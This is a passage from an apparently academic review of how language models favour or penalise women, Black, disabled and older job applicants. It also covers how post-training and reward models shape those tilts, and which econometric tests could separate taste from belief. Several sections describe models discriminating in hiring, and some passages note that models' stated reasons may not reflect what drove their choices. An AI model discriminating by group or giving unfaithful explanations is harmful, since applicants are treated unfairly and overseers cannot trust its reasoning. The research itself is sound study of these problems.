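|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +1.19 | +1.31 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
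| Black | +0.87 | +0.99 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Disabled | −1.61 | −0.90 | −0.37 | −0.22 |

On this measure, the fivefold growth for women shrinks to a rise of about 10% in years of education, 16% in work experience and 48% in technology skills. The disability penalty falls by between a quarter and just under a half, depending on the qualification. These rates are rough. If we treat the estimates as independent, the base rate for women has a standard error of about a quarter of a year of education, so its rise could be due to chance. The fall for disability is a little over twice its standard error.

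The log ratio shows that group membership changes the outcome more often in tuned models, which is what matters to an applicant. The trade-off rate shows how heavily a model weighs group against merit, so it is the better measure for tracing the origin of the preference. Most of the growth in the log ratio probably reflects tuned models choosing more decisively in general. That growth still makes the violation of the equal-treatment standard worse in practice, because people screen applicants with tuned models rather than base models.

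Sharpening cannot be the whole story for women, however. Wang and colleagues also let the effect of gender vary with the share of women in the occupation. For jobs of average pay and size, their coefficients imply these log ratios:

| Occupation | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of women | −0.002 | +0.109 |
| Largest share of women | +0.052 | +0.146 |

Sharpening multiplies existing preferences by four or five, so it cannot create a preference where none existed. Yet tuned models clearly favour women in the most male-dominated occupations, where base models showed no preference. In the most female-dominated occupations, women's advantage grew less than the qualification weights did. Post-training seems to have given women a fairly even boost across occupations, on top of a weaker pattern learned from text. Training that opposes sexism without reference to particular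 jobs would be expected to have this effect, and a general influence of this kind seemed necessary to explain the conflicting results on male-dominated jobs.

### Training data and internal activity

To find what in post-training might be responsible, Wang and colleagues had language models classify the safety portion of Olmo 3's published supervised examples. Gender came up in 5.8% of these examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The differences were wider among examples about how a group is perceived or treated, where disability came up in 22% fewer than gender and 33% fewer than race. Among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, it came up in 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race. The classifications agreed with human labels at least 98% of the time.

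They also measured how a demographic label affects the model's internal activity. They took a pair of résumés, changed one label on the first (from non-disabled to disabled, for instance) and recorded the change in activity at each layer of the network. They then calculated how far that change pointed towards the answer "1", which selects the first candidate, and away from "2". To isolate the shift due to post-training, they averaged the results over 1,770 pairs and subtracted the base model's average from the tuned model's.

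In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the shift at the final layer was +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift was positive for all three but lowest for disability, at +0.049. It was also lowest for disability in a smaller Olmo and in a large Qwen model.

The order of the shifts (race, then gender, then disability) matches the order of the groups in the training examples about treatment and equality, which is suggestive but gives only three points from one dataset. Across the ten pairs, the tuned models' advantage was larger for women than for Black candidates, the reverse of that order. The internal shifts also have the same weakness as the regression coefficients, because a model whose answers become more decisive will show larger effects of every label, whatever its training data contained about the groups.

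The counts also cover only supervised examples, and the matched pairs cannot show whether a tilt came from these examples or from preference tuning. Wang and colleagues did not retrain any model. A direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the examples about prejudice and compare the hiring decisions.

### The same comparison with names

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), a second study of matched pairs, found a much weaker result. It compared base and tuned models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Mistral. The models chose between two short profiles for jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree. Names signalled race and sex, and the graduation year signalled age.

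Post-training raised the callback rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black names relative to White ones and by 1.1 points for women relative to men. A few models account for much of both shifts. The callback rate for Black names minus that for White names went from −7.1 to −0.2 points in Gemma 3 and from −6.5 to +1.0 in Granite 4. Without those two models, the average shift for race is close to zero. Post-training corrected Gemma's bias without overcorrecting it, and overcorrected Granite's by one point. For gender, the outlier is Nvidia's Nemotron, whose advantage for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the average shift is half a point, which is still statistically significant.

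In this study too, the match between applicant and vacancy explained much more of the variation in decisions after post-training, rising from 9.3% in the base models to 16.5% in the tuned ones. The share explained by demographics was almost unchanged, at 1.5% and 1.6%. The advantage for women averaged 2.0 points in the base models and 3.1 in the tuned ones, so most of it also predates post-training.

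The two studies differ in their models, jobs and résumés, but the identity cue is probably an important part of the explanation. Tamkin and colleagues found that race had a much smaller effect in Claude 2 when only a name indicated it than when the prompt stated it. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tested for covert racial bias, the kind that dialect can reveal without any mention of race. In its initial experiments, reinforcement learning from human feedback made no meaningful difference to such bias, whatever the technique, dataset or base model. If post-training teaches a model to be careful or generous when a group is mentioned, explicit labels should produce the largest change, names a smaller one and dialect the least. These results follow that order, although no single experiment has compared all three cues before and after post-training.

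### Which stage is responsible

Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model as it stood after each stage of post-training. Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on these checkpoints, with the following differences in callback rates, in percentage points:

| Applicant | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name, relative to White | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
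| Woman, relative to man | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Over 40, relative to under 40 | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed a small advantage for Black names and doubled the penalty for older applicants. Preference tuning changed very little. The loss of the racial advantage is striking because a 32-billion-parameter Olmo also showed the largest internal shift towards Black candidates in response to explicit race labels.

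The same model family shows a different pattern when it writes stories. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter Olmo write about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, though some of it may be because the base model needed a differently worded prompt. The later increases are uncertain because the intervals for the three stages overlap.

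In nearly all of the 84 occupations checked, the base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce. Post-training raised the rate further but didn't change the ranking of jobs, and carpenters and mechanics were still mostly men. This resembles the uniform increase in the hiring data, although writing about women more often in stories is not the same as preferring them for jobs.

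Gadhia and colleagues then searched the supervised examples for a cause. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations referred mostly to men. A model that simply copied these proportions would not have shifted so far towards women. The shift must therefore come from what the model learned about gender from the examples, from later training stages, or from an amplification of the base model's existing lean.

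The decisive stage is sometimes DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a different learned preference, for harmless options, through the Olmo checkpoints. In the version trained for conversation, the preference was flat until DPO and then jumped. It never appeared in the version trained for long reasoning, which also went through DPO. The preference data ranked chat replies for the conversational version and the quality of reasoning for the other, so the content of the comparisons seems to matter more than the method.

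When post-training stages run in a fixed order, each stage inherits the effects of the one before, so its own effect is hard to isolate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) avoids this problem by training models along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by either DPO or reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning followed by both in either order. Training before the final stage usually used balanced data, so that most models entered that stage with no strong preference. Applying this design to hiring could show whether preference tuning adds a tilt of its own.

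### Tilts without any attempt at correction

Post-training can create demographic gaps even when nobody is trying to correct a bias. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a small base model supervised training on 10,000 conversations that never refer to people. The model then treated demographic groups nearly alike, though it was not very helpful. Next, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning with a public reward model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in race or sex. The answers improved, but the gaps between groups widened, both in open-ended replies and in the yes-or-no decisions from the Claude 2 study.

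The reward model was part of the cause. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White or male person, yet most audits find that language models tilt the other way. The bonus does not carry over to the language model because the training algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that applies to all of them cancels out. But if the reward model scores different kinds of answer higher for different groups, such as a warm tone for one and a plain list for another, the language model learns to treat those groups differently.

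Other reward models also react to identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of an answer could change which answers the models preferred. These experiments show that preference tuning can produce a tilt as a side effect. They do not explain why the tilt so often favours women, and the gaps that Demir and colleagues report mainly measure its size rather than its direction. One-sided examples about prejudice remain the better explanation for the direction, though an indirect one.

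### Why disability differs

The tuned models that Wang and colleagues studied penalise disabled candidates, though far less than human employers do. This suggests that post-training does not teach models to favour every group that faces prejudice. The researchers link the penalty to the smaller number of training examples that defend disabled people. They also point out that American law banned discrimination by race and sex in 1964 but gave disabled people comparable protection only in 1990, and that far fewer experiments have studied disability.

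A shortage of supportive examples could explain a smaller advantage, but not a growing penalty. Sharpening explains the growth more simply. If post-training had multiplied the base models' disability penalty by the same factor as the qualification weights, between 3.4 and 4.5, the log ratio would have gone from −0.035 to between −0.116 and −0.156. It reached only −0.087. The same calculation for women predicts between +0.085 and +0.115, and the actual figure is +0.126. By this measure, post-training helped disabled candidates at least as much as it helped women, but disabled candidates started from a penalty and women from an advantage. The base coefficients are too imprecise to compare the amounts of help closely, but they suggest that much of the asymmetry came from the text the base models were trained on.

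The penalty grew more in the occupations where disabled workers are most common (from −0.038 to −0.125) than in those where they are rarest (from −0.031 to −0.050). A model that judged disabled applicants by how many disabled people hold the job would show the opposite pattern.

Fair treatment by race and sex usually means treating everyone the same, but American law also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Even a sympathetic text about disabled workers may therefore discuss their needs and what employers must provide. Training on such text could strengthen a model's association between disability and cost while discouraging open prejudice.

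Models' stated reasons fit this account. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) presented five tuned models with three candidates who were identical except that one reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate who reported no disability most often. The reasons they gave included that this candidate would need no accommodations, or would be more adaptable or confident. When the choice was between a man and a woman, or between a Black and a White candidate, the models cited the value of diversity instead.

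A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, and the prompt in this experiment defined a disability as a condition that "substantially limits" major life activities, which invites doubts about the candidate. Reward models are not uniformly inaccurate on questions about disability. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), one reward model's accuracy on the disability questions of the BBQ bias test ranged from 43% for autistic people to 63% for people with cerebral palsy. Its accuracy on questions about Black people was within that range, at 48%.

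Models also count age, another protected characteristic, against applicants. In eight of the ten pairs tested by Bone and colleagues, the model became harsher towards older applicants after post-training. The average shift across all ten pairs was 3.6 points against older applicants, and the change was far more consistent than for race or sex. An early graduation date can suggest outdated skills, much as a disability can suggest a need for adjustments. Plenty of training examples teach models not to draw such conclusions from race or sex. Without similar examples for age and disability, post-training could make models give more weight to both, because it does so for anything that seems relevant to the job.

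## Econometric tests that could separate the explanations

A taste for a group, a correct inference about it and a false belief about it can all lead an employer to the same hiring decisions. Economists have therefore developed tests that combine the decisions with other evidence, such as better information about the applicants, the employer's own beliefs, or the later performance of the people hired. Researchers can adapt most of these tests to language models. They can also run a test that is impossible with people, by retraining the same model on different data.

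### Why decisions alone are not enough

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) models an employer who uses the signal-extraction formula to estimate an applicant's quality from a score and the average quality of the applicant's group, then hires anyone whose estimate reaches a bar. An employer with a taste against a group sets a higher bar for its members, while an employer with a belief about the group uses a different average in the estimate.

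Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.5, and the employer thinks that the comparison group averages 50 and hires its members at an estimate of 50. They then need a score of 50. Three quite different employers could demand 54 from another group:

| Employer | Believed group average | Bar for the group | Score needed, one test | Mean score needed, two tests | Mean score needed, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
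| Belief only | 46 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 50.8 |
| Some of each | 48 | 51 | 54 | 52.5 | 51.6 |
| Taste only | 50 | 52 | 54 | 53 | 52.4 |

With one test, all three employers make the same decision about each applicant. Bohren and colleagues call the set of preferences and beliefs that produce the same discrimination an *isodiscrimination curve*. A correspondence experiment can show which curve an employer is on, but not the employer's position on it.

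Researchers have often avoided the problem by assuming that employers' beliefs are correct. If both groups really average 50, researchers who assume this will mistake the "belief only" employer for one with a taste worth two points. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 articles on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the discrimination was taste-based or statistical, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

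### Varying the information

The last two columns of the table show how more information separates the three employers. The mean of two tests has a reliability of 2/3, and the mean of five has a reliability of 5/6. As tests accumulate, the score that each employer demands approaches the bar. The distance still to go halves whenever the number of tests doubles, so two measurements are enough to find the bar:

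bar = 2 × (mean score needed with two tests) − (score needed with one test)

This gives 2 × 52 − 54 = 50 for the "belief only" employer and 2 × 53 − 54 = 52 for the "taste only" employer. The demands of the "taste only" employer also fall, from 54 to 52.4, because each point on a more reliable test counts for more. A gap that shrinks with information therefore shows statistical discrimination only if it shrinks towards zero.

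The method works only if the extra information is of the same kind, such as more scores from the same test. If an employer thought education was more informative for men and test scores more informative for women, adding test scores to a résumé would change several beliefs at once. The existing experiments on models have this problem because they changed the kind of information as well as the amount. *JobFair* cut whole résumés to different lengths, and the Bocconi team added details of education and experience.

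Wang, Shen and Thaler use a similar contrast. Some of their candidates have no work experience, and the résumés of these candidates have no work section. That section also contains the descriptions of general skills, so the model can't see those either. The table gives the log ratios for the 20 tuned models, and the same effects converted to years of education:

| Characteristic | Log ratio, with experience | Log ratio, without | Years of education, with experience | Years of education, without |
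|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.136 | +0.096 | +1.02 | +0.42 |
| Black | +0.094 | +0.075 | +0.71 | +0.33 |
| Disabled | −0.072 | −0.121 | −0.54 | −0.53 |

The log ratio moves against all three groups when experience is missing, although the change for Black candidates could be due to chance. The study also found that general skills raise the log odds more for all three groups than for White, non-disabled men. One standard deviation of skill adds 0.192 for a White, non-disabled man, compared with 0.321 if the candidate is a woman instead, 0.310 if Black and 0.329 if disabled.

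Wang and colleagues interpret both patterns as similar to statistical discrimination by human employers. Low expectations of a group would hurt it more when the résumé contains less information, and the allowance for obstacles described earlier would raise the return to skills. They leave open whether the models' implied beliefs are accurate.

This reading only partly fits the results for women, who lead whether or not information is missing, and by more on the fuller résumés. If the models filled in missing information less favourably for women, women should trail on sparse résumés and draw level on fuller ones. If the models filled it in more favourably, women's lead should be largest on sparse résumés. The allowance for obstacles can produce the observed pattern through statistical inference alone. A simpler explanation is that the models favour women in general but fill in missing experience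 unfavourably for them, which partly cancels the advantage.

The fall from 0.136 to 0.096 is still evidence of some inference, because a fixed taste for women would not produce it. When experience is missing, the weight on a year of education rises from 0.133 to 0.228. If it rose because the models' choices became less noisy, then with a fixed taste the weight on being a woman would have grown by the same factor, to about 0.23. If education only became more informative, the weight on being a woman would have stayed at 0.136.

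The disability penalty is harder to interpret. It grew by almost the same factor as the weight on education, so it hardly changed when measured in years of education. Low expectations of disabled candidates could cause this, but so could a fixed dislike of them combined with less noisy choices. In the tuned models from the matched pairs, the penalty grew from 0.84 to 1.09 years of education, which favours low expectations as the explanation.

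A more controlled experiment gives no clearer answer. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers in France from every combination of skills, experience, price, reputation and other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each profile with 16 project descriptions and gave a hiring probability on a ten-point scale. On average, female and Arabic names changed the score by 0.002 points or less. But the same attribute could count differently depending on the name, and no single belief about the group explains the three differences below. Developers with no completed projects lost about 1.2 points, and those with Arabic names lost a further 0.07, as expected if the model makes a lower guess about them when there is no track record. Yet the model also took an extra 0.04 points from Arabic names with five completed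 projects but no quality badge, a proportionally larger extra penalty even though the profile contained more information. It also penalised too little experience slightly less when the name was Arabic.

### Asking for beliefs and supplying the facts

A more direct approach is to ask employers what they believe. Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 mathematics questions, then had 577 others act as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles listing age, sex, nationality and some irrelevant details, and made a wage offer for each. Employers earned one cent for each correct answer by a worker they hired, so wage gaps can be compared directly with performance gaps. The employers also estimated each group's average score.

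| Comparison | Wage gap, cents | True gap, answers | Believed gap, answers | "Taste" if beliefs were correct | Taste given actual beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 | −2.79 | +0.58 |

The last two columns subtract the true gap and the believed gap, respectively, from the wage gap. The employers wrongly thought that Americans performed worse, and paid them slightly more than that belief justified. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were correct would conclude that they disliked Americans. Likewise, most of the apparent taste against men comes from employers underestimating how much better the men performed.

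The experimenters then told the employers each group's true average and had them make ten more offers. The premium for Indian workers halved. This suggests that the employers had been misinformed, since people who hold a false belief because they dislike a group should be less willing to give it up. Correcting a false belief can also increase discrimination. The gap between men and women widened by 0.64 cents, because the employers learned that the men's lead was larger than they had thought.

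A researcher could follow the same steps with a model, asking for its hiring decisions in one set of requests and its estimates of each group's performance in another. But the stated estimate may not be the one that affects the decision. Vitali and Banaji found that models criticise people for drawing conclusions from gender, even though the same models use gender in probability puzzles. A model that has learned to criticise such conclusions may answer that men and women perform equally well, even if its decisions depend on a different estimate. The researcher would then record a believed gap of zero and wrongly attribute the whole tilt to taste.

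A model's stated reasons for a choice have the same weakness, and they may not mention productivity. The models that Kamruzzaman and Kim tested often cited diversity, and disproportionately chose Black and Hispanic candidates. If diversity really was the reason, the choice did not depend on a belief about who would work better. It would count as a taste, either the model's own or one it predicted the employer would have.

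Researchers can test a model's assumptions about groups indirectly, by having it answer questions as many different people and inferring the assumptions from its answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with real surveys. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. Models can therefore exaggerate how much group membership reveals about a person, the kind of error that inaccurate statistical discrimination requires. But the comparison covers political groups and their opinions, so it does not show what models assume about how well women or Black applicants work.

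Supplying facts may work better than asking for beliefs, because the researcher needs to observe only the decisions. One version of a hiring prompt could report that men and women in the job have the same average output, and others could report a lead for either sex. A tilt that comes from a belief should change with the reported figures, while a taste should add a constant gap whatever the figures are. The prompt might also change the answer by hinting at what the user wants, so the experiment needs a control. Bohren and colleagues describe one that Coffman, Exley and Niederle used with people, which keeps the performance figures the same but replaces gender with a label that carries no stereotype, such as birth month. Any remaining difference between the two versions is then due to taste.

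### Checking how the chosen candidates perform

Becker proposed looking at outcomes after the decision. If an employer holds women to a lower standard, women who barely qualify should perform worse than men who barely qualify. Researchers rarely know who barely qualified, so the usual *outcome test* compares the average performance of everyone hired from each group.

Using average outcomes in place of marginal ones can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of success. Applicants from group A have a chance of either 10% or 90%, and applicants from group B have a chance of either 10% or 60%. The employer hires the stronger applicants from both groups, so 90% of the hires from A succeed and 60% of the hires from B do. The outcome test would indicate that A faced a higher bar, although the bar was 50% for everyone. Economists call this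 the problem of *infra-marginality*, because the averages include people well above the margin.

Adding the hiring rates does not always solve the problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an invented example about police searches. Officers search 71% of the drivers in one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches. In the other group, the figures are 64% and 44%. These figures could arise if officers search the first group on weaker suspicion (a 30% chance of contraband, compared with 35% for the second). They could equally arise if officers search the second group on weaker suspicion (25%, compared with 30% for the first) and its drivers are easier to tell apart by risk. The paper's *threshold test* estimates the search thresholds and the distribution of risk together, but it has to assume a mathematical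 form for the distribution.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a more cautious rule: infer a higher bar for a group only when its members are both accepted less often and more successful once accepted. They prove that this inference is correct if one group's share of the people with a given estimated chance of success either always rises or always falls as that chance increases. The condition is plausible when both groups are about equally hard to judge, and it held approximately in their data on lending, law students, bail and police searches.

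The example with groups A and B breaks this condition because everyone with a 60% chance belongs to B and everyone with a 90% chance belongs to A. If half the applicants in each group are strong, the hiring rates are equal and the rule is correctly inconclusive. But if only 40% of A's applicants are strong, A's applicants are hired at a lower rate than B's and succeed more often once hired, so the rule wrongly indicates discrimination.

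The combined rule can still prevent mistakes. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applied it to peer review, with comparisons by gender, by institutional prestige, and between Western, industrialised countries and the rest of the world. In the last comparison, citations to accepted papers differed as they would if one side faced a higher bar. A plain outcome test would have indicated discrimination, but the combined rule did not, because the acceptance decisions showed no matching gap.

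Even a perfect outcome test could not distinguish taste from false beliefs about group averages. An employer who uses correct averages requires the same true chance of success from everyone, while an employer who has a taste for or against a group, or who has the averages wrong, does not. Bohren and colleagues show that the test can at most rule out accurate statistical discrimination.

To run it on a model, a researcher needs real people whose later performance is known, since invented résumés have no outcomes. An employer could have a model score the original applications of its past recruits. The scores would show who was close to the cut-off, so the researcher could compare those people directly, which is an advantage over testing a human recruiter. But the employer would have no outcomes for people it had rejected. Discrimination might also have affected the performance records. Bohren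 and colleagues cite baseball pitchers from minority groups, who anticipate unfair calls from umpires and change how they play, which makes their statistics look worse.

### Correcting for an unequal spread

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman (1993) raised an objection that applies even to a perfectly matched correspondence experiment. Employers know that a résumé leaves things out, and they may think that the hidden qualities vary more in one group than in another. Suppose that two groups have the same average, that the résumés in an experiment fall 20 points short of the bar, and that the hidden qualities follow a normal distribution. An applicant gets a callback if the hidden part makes up the difference:

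| Position of the résumé | Callbacks, spread of 10 | Callbacks, spread of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points below the bar | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 15 points below the bar | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 20 points above the bar | 97.7% | 90.9% |

The group with the wider spread gets four times as many callbacks as the other group when résumés are weak, but fewer when they are strong, even though the employer applies the same bar to both groups and expects the same average from each.

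Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to correct for this if the résumés vary in quality. The probability of a callback depends on the distance from the bar divided by the spread. In the example, this is −20 ÷ 10 = −2.00 for one group and −20 ÷ 15 = −1.33 for the other. A qualification worth five points raises the first figure by 0.50 and the second by 0.33. The ratio of these increases, 1.5, is also the ratio of the spreads. Multiplying −1.33 by 1.5 gives −2.00, so both groups are equally far from the bar, and the whole gap in callbacks comes from the difference in spread.

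The correction assumes that a qualification is worth the same in both groups. Researchers can partly test this assumption when the résumés vary in several qualifications. If the groups differ only in spread, the effect of every qualification should be larger in one group by the same factor.

Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. The uncorrected estimate was that a Black name lowered the callback rate by about 3 percentage points. The corrected estimates split this into a penalty of 5.4 to 8.6 points and an offsetting gain of 2.8 to 6.2 points from a wider spread. The original experiment may therefore have understated discrimination, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant. The corrected penalty still combines taste with any belief about group averages, so the method removes only one form of statistical discrimination.

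When a model gives yes-or-no answers, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, a small gap between groups could arise because the model's assessments vary more for one group, and the gap could reverse if the applicants were stronger or weaker. This difference in variability matters much less when a model must choose between two people. If a man and a woman have the same average assessment, the model picks each half the time, however much the assessments vary.

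The results of Wang and colleagues also allow Neumark's check. The table shows how much each qualification counts for a woman, a Black candidate or a disabled candidate, divided by how much it counts for a White, non-disabled man:

| Qualification | Female | Black | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Work experience | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Grade average | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
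| Technology skills | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| General skills | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

A difference in spread would make the figures in each column equal. All but the figure for general skills are close to 1 in every column, so the spreads are probably similar and the tilts are not an artefact of a difference between them. If the models treated women's résumés as more reliable, women should also get more credit for experience and grades, but the extra credit there is 4% or less. The premium for general skills may be partly an effect of occupation. Candidates in the same pair apply for the same occupation, and occupations differ in the skills they require, so a tilt that is larger in highly skilled occupations could look like a higher return to skill.

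### Making the tilt costly

Making discrimination more expensive should reduce it if it comes from a taste, but not if it comes from correct group averages, because an employer with more money at stake has more reason to use those averages. An employer with false beliefs loses money without knowing it, so higher stakes reduce discrimination only if they lead the employer to check those beliefs.

The experiments with qualified candidates come close to measuring how much merit a model gives up to favour women, because the man is sometimes better qualified. In the study by Wang and colleagues, being a woman adds 0.119 to the log odds of selection and a year of work experience adds 0.522. The advantage is worth 0.119 ÷ 0.522 ≈ 0.23 years of experience, or about twelve weeks. If the man has one more year of experience and the candidates are otherwise identical, the woman wins about 40% of the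 time, compared with about 37% without the advantage. The advantage therefore affects the choice but seldom outweighs a substantial difference in merit.

Like any trade-off rate, this one could reflect a belief instead of a taste. A researcher could run the stricter test suggested earlier, which gives the model each candidate's measured output and tells it to maximise output, and vary the difference in output until the model chose each candidate half the time. If that happened when the difference was zero, the tilt would have disappeared under these conditions. If the model still favoured a woman who produced 2% less, it would be giving up output to choose her, and repeating the test with larger differences would show how much it would give up.

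The greater difficulty is that a model answering separate requests has no stake in its choices. Economists can give human recruiters one. In an *incentivised résumé rating* experiment, which Hoffmann and colleagues propose as the human counterpart of their own study, recruiters know that the profiles are fictional, but their ratings determine which real candidates they will later hear about, so a careless or dishonest rating harms the recruiter. A prompt can tell a model about lost profit, but the response then shows how the model follows instructions about costs as much as how strong its preference is. Rewarding the model for its output during further training would create a real incentive, but it would also change the model being tested.

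### Comparing training stages and retraining

Researchers can observe a language model before and after training, then repeat at least some of that training without certain texts, which they can't do with a human recruiter's lifetime of reading.

Comparing base and tuned models can help explain why models favour some groups, as well as measure how much they do. In Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, the base models already gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates extra credit for general skills. After post-training, that extra credit was 3.6, 5.2 and 2.8 times as large, respectively. But the basic weight on general skills, for a White, non-disabled man, became 4.8 times as large. The less random choices of tuned models could therefore explain most of the growth in the extra credit.

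The loss from missing experience seems more likely to be new in the tuned models. In the base models, it was indistinguishable from zero for all three groups. In the tuned models, it was −0.069 for women, −0.053 for Black candidates and −0.084 for disabled candidates. Post-training may have taught the models to fill gaps in a résumé with a guess based on the group. It may instead have made an existing tendency detectable, since the base models' choices were so noisy that an effect a quarter of this size would have gone undetected.

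This pattern has little effect on the overall tilts, because most candidates have some experience. By the study's calculation, post-training lowers an average candidate's log odds by 0.011 to 0.015 through missing information, depending on the group. It raises them through the rewards for qualifications by 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates.

Retraining with and without the examples about prejudice, the direct test suggested earlier, would give stronger evidence about the cause. Two more copies of the base model should be trained for comparison. One would be trained without an equal number of unrelated examples, to check whether the amount of training was responsible. The other would be trained with the sexes swapped in the examples about prejudice, so that most of them defended men. If one-sided examples cause the advantage for women, it should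 shrink when those examples are removed, shrink or reverse when the sexes are swapped, and stay the same when only unrelated examples are removed. Each version would need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the advantage. Demir and colleagues' experiment shows that such work is feasible with small models.

Even a successful retraining experiment would show only where a tilt came from. To find out whether training had produced a taste or a belief, the researcher would have to run the information, belief and price tests on each copy of the model.

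### The tests compared

Overcorrection has its own column below only for completeness, since it makes a distinct prediction in just one of the tests.

| Test | Taste | Statistical discrimination | Overcorrection | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the information | A gap remains however much information there is | The gap shrinks towards zero | None of its own | Partly: *JobFair*, the Bocconi team and Wang and colleagues also changed the kind of information |
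| Elicit beliefs, then supply facts | Beliefs do not account for the gap, and facts do not remove it | Beliefs account for the gap; if they are false, the gap follows the facts | None of its own | Partly: *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared implied beliefs with facts, but not with hiring decisions |
| Outcome test | The favoured group does worse at the margin | Equal success at the margin if beliefs are correct, unequal if false | None of its own | Not in the hiring audits discussed |
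| Correct for unequal spread | The gap remains | The part due to spread disappears; the part due to averages remains | None of its own | Partly: the published results of Wang and colleagues allow the check on qualifications |
| Make the tilt costly | The gap shrinks as the price rises | Higher stakes do not reduce the gap unless beliefs are false and the facts become known | None of its own | Partly: qualifications serve as a price, but without measured output |
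| Compare training stages or retrain | No prediction about timing | Associations learned from text should already affect the base model | The base model disfavours the group, and post-training reverses this | Stages: yes, by Wang and colleagues and Bone and colleagues. Retraining without the examples about prejudice: not in these studies |

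## What theories of human discrimination may leave out

Most of these tests assume that a tilt comes from a taste or a belief, but some tilts in language models may come from neither. A taste implies a stable trade-off between group and merit, and an inference should weaken as better information arrives. In both cases, it should make no difference whether an employer learns the group from a form, a name or a hobby. Yet language models sometimes favour a group when the prompt names it but disfavour the same group when only a hobby or dialect reveals it. Their preferences can also change with the wording of the question.

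The argument needs tilts that change direction, because a change in size proves little. Suppose that a model's tilt depends on the probability it assigns to an applicant being Black:

tilt = T × (p₁ − p₀)

Here T is the tilt when the model is certain that an applicant is Black, p₁ is the probability that the applicant is Black given the cue, and p₀ is that probability for the comparison applicant. Both taste and inference fit this equation. If a label raises the probability from 0 to 1 and a name raises it only to 0.2, the name produces a fifth of the label's tilt. But a cue that makes an applicant seem more likely to be Black cannot turn an advantage into a penalty unless it also conveys other information.

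Names are weak cues to race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models guess the race of people asking for advice. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% from a first name, depending on the list of names. An ordinary taste or belief could therefore explain why audits that use names find smaller racial tilts than audits that use labels.

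### The approved-answer hypothesis

The main alternative is that post-training has taught models which answers people rate highly when a request raises the subject of a group such as women or Black applicants. On this view, when a request does not raise it, the model falls back on associations from its training text. The model has no general preference for these groups and makes no estimate of how well their members work. This learned habit is one possible result of overcorrection.

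A rough equation shows how the direction could change:

tilt = A × v − S × r

The net advantage is Av − Sr, where A is the strength of the approved response and v is how plainly the prompt raises the subject of the group, from 0 to 1. S is the strength of an unfavourable association from text, and r is how strongly the cue triggers it. If A is 5 points and S is 3, an explicit label with v and r both at 1 gives an advantage of 2 points. A hobby with v at 0.1 and r at 0.6 gives 0.5 − 1.8, a penalty of 1.3 points.

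Several predictions follow. Explicit group labels should produce the largest advantage, while subtle cues should produce little advantage or a penalty. Post-training should widen this gap. Wording that evokes fairness should increase the advantage even if it adds nothing about the applicant, and more information about the applicant's ability should not reduce it. If training rewards approved reasons as well as approved choices, a model should omit the group from its reasoning where mentioning it would look bad and cite it where diversity is an accepted reason.

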